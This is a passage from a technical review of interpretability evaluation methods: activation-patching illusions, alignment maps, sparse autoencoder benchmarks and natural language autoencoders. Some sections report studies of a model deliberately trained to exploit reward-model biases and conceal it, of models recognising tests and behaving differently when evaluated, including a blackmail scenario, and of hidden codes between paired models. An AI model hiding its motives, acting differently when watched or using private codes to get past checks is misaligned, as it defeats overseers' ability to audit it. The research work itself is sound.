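Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches in activations from a run with the input 3, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The two runs differ by 2 on the first unit and 0 on the second. The patch spreads this difference over both units, adding 1 to each, so (1, 0, 1) becomes (2, 1, 1). The output is now 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as for an input of 3, even though the patch did not change the third unit, which normally determines the output by itself.

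Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search, whose training objective is to find a direction along which patching changes the output in the desired way. In a feed-forward layer that seemed to contribute little to the indirect-object task, they found a direction that reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. The reduction fell to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer.

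The direction also worked on sentences with new names, objects and templates, so testing on new data did not expose the problem. The search could even find a more powerful direction after the layer's weights were replaced with random numbers.

The same checks supported a different direction, this one in the residual stream, the running total to which all the model's layers add their results. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's average preference. The reduction was still 127.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the name movers can't read, and 123.6% when they patched the whole residual stream at that point. Comparing a patch with these two variants seems a useful test, since an illusory direction can do well with the original patch but fail with the variants.

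Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The small network shows why the definition is contentious. With different axes for the hidden units, its output can be written as x − x + x, where the first term comes from the supposedly illusory direction and the other two cancel, so the illusory direction carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues accept this description for the small network. In GPT-2, however, a similar description would require axes that mix activations from different components, and they find it implausible that so many layers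 contain signals that cancel perfectly. Under either description, a successful patch shows that a direction can control the output, but not that the model normally uses it to do so.

### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

Researchers sometimes make the more ambitious claim that a network implements a particular algorithm. They test it by changing a variable in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking whether both give the same output. To find the corresponding change, they train an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The score is the share of changes for which the outputs agree, and the map is trained to increase that same agreement.

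Most of these maps are linear and only rotate the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that every layer preserves enough information to identify the input, and that some setting of each layer's activations can produce each possible output. Roughly, a sufficiently complex map can then recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and set the activations to produce it, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

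In tests on the indirect-object task with Pythia language models, non-linear maps perfectly matched a simple algorithm to untrained networks with random weights. One Pythia model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a complex map scored almost perfectly throughout the model's training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

The practical danger is smaller than the theorem suggests, because the theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. On a number-comparison task, Sutter and colleagues' maps never exceeded about 50% for one of the algorithms, which they attribute to the maps not being complex enough. They also tested a map on names that it had not seen in training, and it failed. Testing on new names is therefore a useful safeguard against overly flexible maps, although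 it did not expose the subspace illusion.

An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) links this to which changes to a network should count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. According to the paper, no pretrained large language model was known to represent a variable in such an algorithm non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that neural networks in general represent some concepts non-linearly. Their own results inclined them to favour linear maps here, but they could not formally justify that intuition.

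*Parasite Features* (2026) finds that even some linear maps link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable the researcher is looking for. More flexible maps make such false matches more likely. With one such map, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. When a match is false, the real variable may still exist elsewhere in the model.

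### Validation metric substitution

Lin and Liu use the term "validation metric substitution" for supporting a causal claim with a good score without stating the assumptions this requires. For the indirect-object circuit, these "identification assumptions" would include that the circuit contains all the relevant pathways, that patching doesn't activate an unused one, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour.

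None of the ten papers in Lin and Liu's first audit had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None of the thirty papers in the second audit had one either, but this adds little evidence because the coders did not read the full texts. Either 19 or 26 papers substituted a score for the assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the two coders. The coders' agreement on this question was 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and only 0.26 on whether papers disclosed their assumptions.

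Some judgments in the smaller audit are also debatable. Lin and Liu recorded no falsifiability test for Wang and colleagues' paper, although its completeness test could have produced evidence against the circuit, and in the hardest cases it did.

The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu ask that any paper making a causal claim should:

1. say in the abstract that the claim is causal;
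2. name the strategy that is meant to establish it;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
4. test each core assumption, or say what finding would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

They acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate and want reviewers to look for real tests. The fourth requirement probably matters most. Patching the whole layer as a comparison exposed the illusory direction in GPT-2, which just writing that patching doesn't activate unused pathways would not have done.

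## When sparse autoencoders are graded on what they were built to do

Circuit researchers look for important parts among components a model already has, such as attention heads. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) creates new parts, called latents, so researchers have to check whether these correspond to anything in the model or are just a convenient way to rewrite its activations. Some of the usual checks measure little more than how well the SAE met its training objective.

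### The objective and its premise

An SAE has two halves. The encoder reads the model's activations x and computes how active each latent is, which for most latents is zero. The decoder has a direction for each latent and adds these directions up to rebuild the activations:

x̂ = z1·d1 + z2·d2 + … + zm·dm + b

Here z1 is the activity of the first latent, d1 is its direction, and b is a constant. In the standard design, training adjusts both halves to minimise

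‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (z1 + z2 + … + zm)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages the use of many latents at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some newer designs limit the number of active latents directly. TopK keeps the k most active latents for each input, while BatchTopK keeps the most active ones across a batch of inputs, so k is only the average number per input.

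The premise is that the model's activations are sparse sums of feature directions, with many more features than x has dimensions but only a few active at a time. Researchers hope that, if this is true, an SAE trained to rebuild x from a few directions will find those same feature directions.

Even if the premise is true, the objective can favour the wrong directions. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, describes a problem called feature absorption. Suppose a model has directions for "mammal" and "pig", at right angles and of length 1, and text about pigs activates both with a strength of 1. An SAE with the two correct latents has a penalty proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. If its "pig" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, that latent alone can rebuild the same activations perfectly with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty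 is lower. The second SAE therefore scores better on the objective, even though its "mammal" latent doesn't activate on text about pigs.

### What each metric adds

Explained variance is the most common measure of reconstruction:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

This metric is the first term of the training objective on a different scale, so a high score shows that training worked. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent at a time, yet give no insight into the model.

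A related metric, loss recovered, measures how well the model still predicts the next word when the rebuilt activations replace the original ones. If the model's prediction loss is 3 normally, 11 with the activations set to zero and 3.4 with the rebuilt ones, the SAE has recovered (11 − 3.4)/(11 − 3) = 95%. This metric reflects how much the reconstruction errors affect the model's predictions, but it still evaluates the reconstruction as a whole and not the individual latents.

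Three other metrics test the latents themselves:

- Automated interpretability: a language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a description. A language model then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy.
- Sparse probing: researchers take texts with a known label, such as the writer's profession, pick the one or few latents whose activity differs most between labels, and train a simple classifier on them.
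- Causal editing: in a test called RAVEL, researchers copy some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still expects people there to speak French. The score averages success at changing one fact and at preserving the others.

None of these appears in the objective, so each adds information. But they test different halves of the SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) showed this by damaging a standard SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B. One version had shuffled decoder directions, so every latent was paired with the wrong direction. Another had random weights but about the same number of active latents as the original.

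| SAE | Sparse probing | Automated interpretability | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Probing and automated interpretability use only the encoder, so they can't detect that the directions are wrong. Even the random SAE's scores look respectable. In SAEBench's interpretability test, 10 of the 14 texts for each latent are chosen at random. If none of those activated the latent, a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right 71% of the time.

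### Good reconstruction, wrong features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs find the right features when activations are built as sparse sums of known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features, and made each artificial activation by adding up a random selection of them, about 20 on average, with varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. They measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest latent, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

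In the simpler version, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which learns an activity threshold for each latent) and Matryoshka (which learns nested sets of latents) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a similarity above 0.8 with any latent. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

In the harder version, feature frequencies varied widely, as they do in real text, from about one sample in 16 to about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Under the formula used to generate the data, the most common 8% of features account for roughly 55% of all feature occurrences, so an SAE can rebuild much of the data while missing most of the features.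 The comparison with TopK is even stronger evidence against using explained variance as a test, because SAEs with the same score differed about fivefold in the number of features they found.

All four designs had the right average number of active latents, but only TopK used exactly 20 for every sample. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this stricter rule leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK may also have done well because the data suited it, though the match is imperfect. Each feature is switched on independently, so about 95% of samples have between 11 and 29 active features, and a design that fixes only the average, like BatchTopK, should suit such data at least as well.

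They also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark whose features are correlated and hierarchical. TopK again came closest to the true features, with an average best similarity of 0.64 for k = 20 and 0.83 for k = 100. The other designs scored between 0.31 and 0.50. At most one of these values of k can equal the true average, so TopK's lead doesn't seem to require an exact match.

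On activations from a real language model, TopK SAEs with some parts fixed at random values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's better recovery was an artifact of the simplified data. They may be right, but this evidence doesn't establish it. On real activations they had only the standard metrics, which may not reflect better recovery, just as explained variance didn't in the harder synthetic test. A more direct test would be to vary the number of active features much more between samples and check whether TopK keeps its lead.

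### SAEs with random parts

The experiments with random parts are the best-known part of the paper. If the standard metrics show that an SAE has learned real features, then an SAE that was prevented from learning them should score much worse. Korznikov and colleagues trained three handicapped versions on activations from Gemma-2-2B:

1. The frozen decoder keeps random directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
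2. The frozen encoder keeps random weights, and only the activity thresholds and the decoder learn.
3. The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and lets each one move, but only while its cosine similarity with its starting point stays at 0.8 or more.

The table gives results for BatchTopK with about 160 active latents out of 73,728. A random guess would score 0.5 on probing.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
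|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The handicapped SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They stress that they are criticizing the metrics, not SAEs in general.

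The conclusion holds, but "random" overstates how handicapped the best version was. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to right angles, with a similarity of about 0.02. A latent that must keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that point. That falls short of the 0.8 standard for recovery but is far above chance, and the encoder had no such limit. Tightening the limit to 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of only about 0.31, lowered the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. Most of the score therefore remained with very little learning in the decoder.

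Chanin's shuffled decoder also makes the interpretability result less surprising. The interpretability score ignores the decoder, so freezing the decoder can affect the score only through what the encoder learns. Freezing the encoder did much more harm, and only about 30% of the latents in that version scored above 0.7.

The handicapped versions also did not always match full training. In three training runs, on two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. It was significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Some of the near-ties in editing mean little, because an edit that changed nothing would score 0 for changing the target fact and 1 for preserving the rest, an average of 0.5. On the second Gemma layer and on Llama, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a handicapped SAE could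 nearly match them without editing successfully.

### SAEs on models that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead and trained ordinary SAEs on its activations. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced all the weights with random numbers of a similar size, in others they kept the trained word embeddings (the numbers that represent each word at the input), and in others they used the untrained model.

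The latents were scored with fuzzing, a test in which a language model sees texts with certain words marked and uses a description of the latent to judge whether the marks show where it is active. For the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped. The gap was wider for the smallest models. The test did detect one control, which scored close to chance because every occurrence of a word got fresh random numbers as its embedding.

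These results make sense if many latents respond to particular words. A random model still gives each word the same embedding every time, and its layers don't erase that information. If activations are a sparse sum, x = Dz, and a layer multiplies them by a random matrix W, the result, (WD)z, is a sparse sum with the same coefficients and new directions. An SAE can then find a latent for the word "Tuesday", and "active on the word Tuesday" is a correct description of it. The score is accurate, but it isn't evidence that the latent reflects anything the model learned.

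Heap and colleagues found that a simple measure, the entropy of a latent's activity across words, did separate trained models from randomised ones. Entropy is zero if the latent responds to only one word and rises as its activity spreads over more. It rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if latents there represent more abstract ideas, but stayed low in randomised models. High entropy isn't enough by itself either, because the control with fresh random embeddings also had it.

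Karvonen and colleagues ran the same kind of check on one layer of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. SAEs scored clearly higher on the trained model than on the random one in sparse probing, but only slightly higher in automated interpretability. The probing gap comes partly from the models themselves, because a classifier trained directly on their activations, without an SAE, was right 94% of the time for the trained model and 84% for the random one.

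Of two more SAEBench metrics, spurious correlation removal (SCR) was higher for the trained model and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) was higher for the random one. SCR starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which, say, all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. Researchers switch off the latents most closely tied to gender and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns on balanced data. If accuracy is 60% before, 75% after, and 90% for a classifier trained without the bias, the score is 15/30 = 0.5. For TPP, they switch off the latents for one profession and check that only the classifier for that profession gets worse. Karvonen and colleagues caution against reading much into the TPP result, because classifiers on the random model start from a lower accuracy and the metric was meant for comparing SAEs on the same model.

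### Auditing the benchmark

Chanin found problems with TPP and SCR even when comparing SAEs on the same model. The audit tested four SAEs at 28 points in their training on Gemma-2-2B. With 50 or more latents switched off, TPP fell for all four SAEs as training continued. SCR fell for two of them even at its standard setting of ten latents.

Chanin treats a metric that falls during training as faulty, which assumes that training makes SAEs better. But training improves the objective, and feature absorption shows that the objective can reward worse latents, so a falling score could be correct. Other evidence against SCR doesn't depend on this assumption. Using synthetic data with known features, Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true directions and activities, and SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents switched off, SCR scores correlated at −0.64 with how closely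 the SAEs matched the true directions, so better SAEs tended to score worse.

The most reliable metric was a larger version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Its score varied by only about 0.2% when Chanin repeated it with different random seeds, compared with 23% for TPP with 50 latents. It also separated different designs more clearly than any other metric except the reconstruction measures. But it is an incomplete test because, like the smaller version, its score didn't change when Chanin shuffled the decoder. It stayed at 0.881.

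The synthetic data came from SynthSAEBench, which makes each activation by adding up a sparse selection of 16,384 known directions. The premise of SAEs is therefore true by construction, and a good result may not carry over to real activations. But a metric that ranks a perfect SAE below imperfect ones on such data has clearly failed. Ordinary sparse probing did much better, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.9 at its standard setting for features the SAEs were large enough to learn. Even modest changes to the data mattered for SCR, whose correlation with the truth ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the benchmark. (The figures for the variants come from only five trained SAEs each.)

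### Comparing latents with human annotations

Human labels provide a standard that doesn't assume sparse sums. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, on photographs in which people had marked birds' features, such as "striped belly", or the objects in a scene. For each concept, they looked for up to three latents that together were active on the right photographs.

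A latent can match a concept by coincidence, for example by responding to a background that usually appears with it. To test for this, they also used an image generator to make pairs of photographs that differ in one respect, such as a bird whose plain breast becomes spotted. The latents matched to "spotted" should switch on, and those matched to "plain" should switch off.

Both tests clearly separated trained SAEs from an untrained one and from random activations. On the edited photographs, scores for the untrained SAE and the random activations dropped to nearly zero. The three existing metrics in the comparison did not consistently separate the trained SAEs from these two baselines. One of them, which measures whether images that are neighbours in the model's activations remain neighbours in the SAE, gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones.

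The two tests sometimes gave conflicting results. On the bird photographs, larger TopK SAEs matched the annotations better, up to 2,048 latents, but their response to the edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. Researchers who relied only on matching would have chosen the larger SAE. Klotz and colleagues recommend using both tests and a moderate number of latents.

This is probably the most independent evidence here, but it doesn't test whether SAEs find what the model uses. The annotations, like other answer keys that people write, give an SAE no credit for finding a pattern that the model uses but nobody has named. The edits show that a latent responds to spots, but they don't show that the model uses the latent for anything. It is also easier to distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one than from a soft-frozen one, and nobody yet knows whether these tests could make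 the harder distinction. The results also might not carry over to language models, because sentences rarely come with a complete list of the concepts they contain.

### Minimum requirements and comparisons

Few researchers claim that the standard metrics prove an SAE correct. Karvonen and colleagues call good reconstruction at a given sparsity "necessary but not sufficient", and Heap and colleagues describe common SAE metrics as "useful but insufficient proxies". The metrics do work to some extent as minimum requirements. If an SAE loses most of what is in the activations, its latents can't be a full account of them, and a low probing score identified the SAE with random weights. But it would be a mistake to rank SAEs by reconstruction. In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than some other SAEs but did better at keeping separate concepts in separate latents.

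The metrics might also help in choosing between SAEs trained on the same model, which is what SAEBench was designed for, even if nobody knows what a given score means on its own. A bias that affects all the candidates equally would cancel out. Chanin found that such comparisons work mainly for SAEs that are very different. When the audit compared four SAEs of different designs or sparsity, the metrics' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44. For four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting, the correlation was 0.08. Only seven of 34 scores could reliably tell these four apart despite the noise from retraining, and four of the seven measured reconstruction. Developers usually choose between similar SAEs, so in practice they may end up choosing by the training objective again.

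Korznikov and colleagues propose training the three handicapped versions alongside any new SAE, on the same data, and reporting the gap for each metric, which takes few extra resources. An interpretability score of 0.90 would then be reported as an advantage of 0.03 over an SAE whose directions stayed close to random. Klotz and colleagues similarly subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, since a larger SAE has more latents that could match a concept by chance.

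## When language models write and grade the explanations

An SAE's latents mean little to a reader until somebody labels them, and a language model usually both writes and tests the labels. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method that doesn't use latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in English and another to reconstruct the activations from the descriptions. They called the pair a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like an SAE, an NLA is trained to reconstruct activations, but it produces text containing claims about the model, which people may believe.

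### From activation to text and back

Both parts of an NLA start as copies of the model under study (the target model), which itself stays fixed. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation:

1. Run the target model on some text and record its activation h at one word. For the main NLAs, this came from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model.
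2. Insert h into a fixed prompt where the numbers for a word would normally go, and have the verbalizer write an explanation z of four or five short snippets.
3. Give z to the reconstructor, which sees neither h nor the original text, and have it estimate h.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce its error, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for explanations that led to small errors.

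Both parts therefore minimise the same loss:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

AR(z) is the activation rebuilt from z. The NLAs for three Claude models explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance, by the same measure researchers use for SAEs.

Training was unstable when it started from plain copies, because the verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to guess what a language model reading each text would be "thinking about", and first trained both parts on the resulting summaries. After this warm start alone, the two parts explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. During later training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had learned from the summaries.

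### Where circularity can enter

The reward does not require the text to be true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) imagine an explanation that makes two claims about an activation, first that it responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and second that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation. If so, deleting the second claim, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score.

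True information can also leave the reward unchanged, as *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small example. Suppose an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. If the reconstructor knows nothing and guesses "right", its squared error is 0, 4, 2 or 2, an average of 2. If a true explanation narrows the options to right and left, the same guess has an error of 0 or 4, which still averages 2, so the reward doesn't rise even though the explanation has ruled out half the possibilities.

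The two parts can also develop a private code, because they begin as the same model and train together. In such a code, a false phrase reliably signals something else to the reconstructor. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found these codes in all five standard training runs on artificial texts whose content was known. Dingeto exposed them by swapping in a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's explanations. The reconstruction depended on 53% to 89% of the claims in the coded parts of the text with the original reconstructor, but on only 8% to 23% with the new one. True claims kept their effect.

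Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own NLAs by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so codes based on exact wording or order are unlikely. But a false claim is still false after paraphrasing, so a code like Dingeto's might go undetected.

The Claude summaries can also introduce false claims. In experiments with a small Qwen model, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested the effect of telling Claude to write false summaries. The resulting NLA explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were not true of the text. The false summaries usually quoted the last word correctly, which may explain much of the score. An NLA trained only on the summary paragraph about the end of the text reached 67%.

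Training did remove irrelevant material. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, the sentence disappeared from the explanations within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. The reward seems effective at removing text that doesn't help reconstruction, whether or not the remaining text is true.

### Checking claims about the input

Readers can check an NLA's claims about the input text against the text itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims were common and that their rate stayed roughly flat during training. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

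Results were worse in independent evaluations of smaller models. Lek and colleagues tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of their claims. In three NLAs they trained themselves, an index of unsupported claims and bad writing rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. In the Qwen experiments with normal summaries, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. The models and judges differ too much to compare these figures directly with those for Opus 4.6. An unsupported claim could also describe a wrong inference the model had made, which comparing the claim with the text can't reveal.

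Dingeto reversed individual claims in a released NLA's explanations to see whether the reconstruction changed. The reconstruction depended on only about 2% of the specific claims. The 2% is a lower bound, because a related control detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time.

The explanations are still informative. In Lek and colleagues' tests of the released NLAs, a language model that saw only the explanation picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that an explanation with false claims can still help someone choose the right account of what a model is doing, if its true claims distinguish that account from the alternatives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and trusting claims more if they recur across explanations at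 several words. They tested these rules only on claims about the input, so nobody knows how well they work for claims about the model's reasoning.

A developer could reward truth directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a language model as a judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones for the last 50 training steps, which made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged. In both cases, the judge can only check claims about the text.

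### Evidence from outside the loop

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used evidence that doesn't depend on the reconstruction score. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it tends to follow with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, changed related words too, and rebuilt an activation from each version. Adding the difference between the two to the model's own activation changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Replacing the model's activation with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation did not change the rhyme.

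In another test, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, and steering in the same way, made the model give odd numbers more often. This is more impressive than the rhyme result because the edit did not include the answer. But the behaviour was fragile, and an attempt to reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface failed. Šekrst and Geld accept that such results show a causal connection, but they object to calling the activation a belief, since a representation of the instructions would respond to the same edit.

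The NLA also led to the discovery of mismatched training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the explanations referred to that language long before the answer began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated response, and then found such examples. Because the data exist independently of the NLA, this is good evidence that the explanations were useful in the search.

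It is less clear that finding the cause required the NLA. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report in *Would this change your answer?* that Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone, both in this case and in three others from the NLA paper. But the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.

A deliberately misaligned model provides a known answer. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional study of biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit these biases and hide this. An auditing agent won if it discovered this motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents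 without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

That is an advantage, although most audits still failed. Two choices may have helped the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations from a layer where earlier research had found the relevant concept, and NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the old rules undervalued it.

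### Why an unspoken belief has no answer key

Developers test models in simulated situations, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for cases where a model recognised a test but never mentioned it. They sampled 50 words from each response and flagged the response if the explanation for any of those words referred to an evaluation. Anthropic reports that this method flagged 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and 16% of runs in a test of destructive actions, but less than 1% of real conversations.

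Nobody can check these figures against the truth. Researchers knew the misaligned Haiku model's motive because they had put it there, and in the poem the model eventually wrote the rhyme. But when a model never expresses a belief, researchers have no similar evidence to check against. Asking the model afterwards isn't a reliable check either, because it may answer dishonestly or realize only then that it was being tested.

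Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that ought to affect the belief. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the readings or left them unchanged in all 11 evaluations. Steering the model towards or away from awareness of a test moved the readings in the expected direction. But as Šekrst and Geld argue, an activation that merely represented artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would also differ between tests and real use. The steering test has a similar weakness, because the steering direction came from comparing a prompt that described a test with one that didn't. The NLA may just have been describing what the researchers had added.

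The percentages also depend heavily on the flagging rule. If references to evaluation were scattered at random, 26% of responses would be flagged even if only 0.6% of explanations contained one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and advise using the readings only for comparisons. The NLA can also miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model openly voiced suspicion in more responses than the NLA flagged.

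### Reading the model or reading the input

Other systems answer questions about activations instead of describing them freely. *LatentQA* trains a language model on activations paired with questions and answers. For instance, researchers can instruct an assistant to talk about quantum mechanics, take activations from the conversation that follows, and ask what the assistant is doing. Activation oracles extend this with additional training tasks, such as reproducing the text that led to an activation.

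Since the answers are known, this training rewards correct ones, unlike the NLA objective. But researchers know the answers only for properties they set up or can read in the text, so answers about hidden beliefs rely on generalisation. The question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained activation oracles of their own, simple rewording shifted scores by about 10%, and the oracles confidently invented explanations.

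If a question can be answered from the input text, a system can get it right without learning anything about how the target model works. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these methods have privileged access, meaning that they obtain information about the model's internal state that its input and output don't already provide. They used questions from earlier benchmarks, such as which currency a country uses. A Llama model that saw only the text averaged 64% accuracy, the same as a verbalizer trained on LatentQA data. Patchscopes, which needs no training, averaged 38%.

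They then trained a target model on facts about invented people. Neither method could recover any of these facts from the target's activations. In the reverse experiment, they trained only the verbalizer on the facts. The methods now gave the correct answers 12% to 50% of the time. Guessing accounts for part of this, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but a method that faithfully read the target's activations would not have produced these answers at all.

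Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, for which the evidence is mixed. Bazzani and Mossing asked a Qwen model to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. The model was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text itself, with almost every phrasing of the question. The NLA therefore revealed information that the model had but didn't report when asked. The same information was available in the text, since the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better when it read only the text. Accuracy on book periods fell with further training, even as reconstruction kept improving.

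Karvonen, Ong and their colleagues tested whether a tool helps to predict how editing a prompt will change a model's behaviour, which is closer to explaining that behaviour. In one case, a Gemma model misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They collected many such experiments and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict the results from the transcript, with or without access to a tool.

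Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs all failed to improve the predictions across two target models and predictors from three companies. The NLA's output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but for edits that mattered, it stated that one caused the other only 0.6% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models to predict their own behaviour, and found that each did no better than the other model did when trained on the same data. Some of the researchers behind this study and Bazzani and Mossing's also worked on the original NLA paper, which if anything makes the negative result more credible.

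The result may not apply to reasoning that prompt edits can't isolate, such as when a model solves a maths problem without writing out any steps. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* concludes that open NLAs can "possibly, but definitely not reliably" reveal the unwritten steps.

### Editing a model to test the metrics

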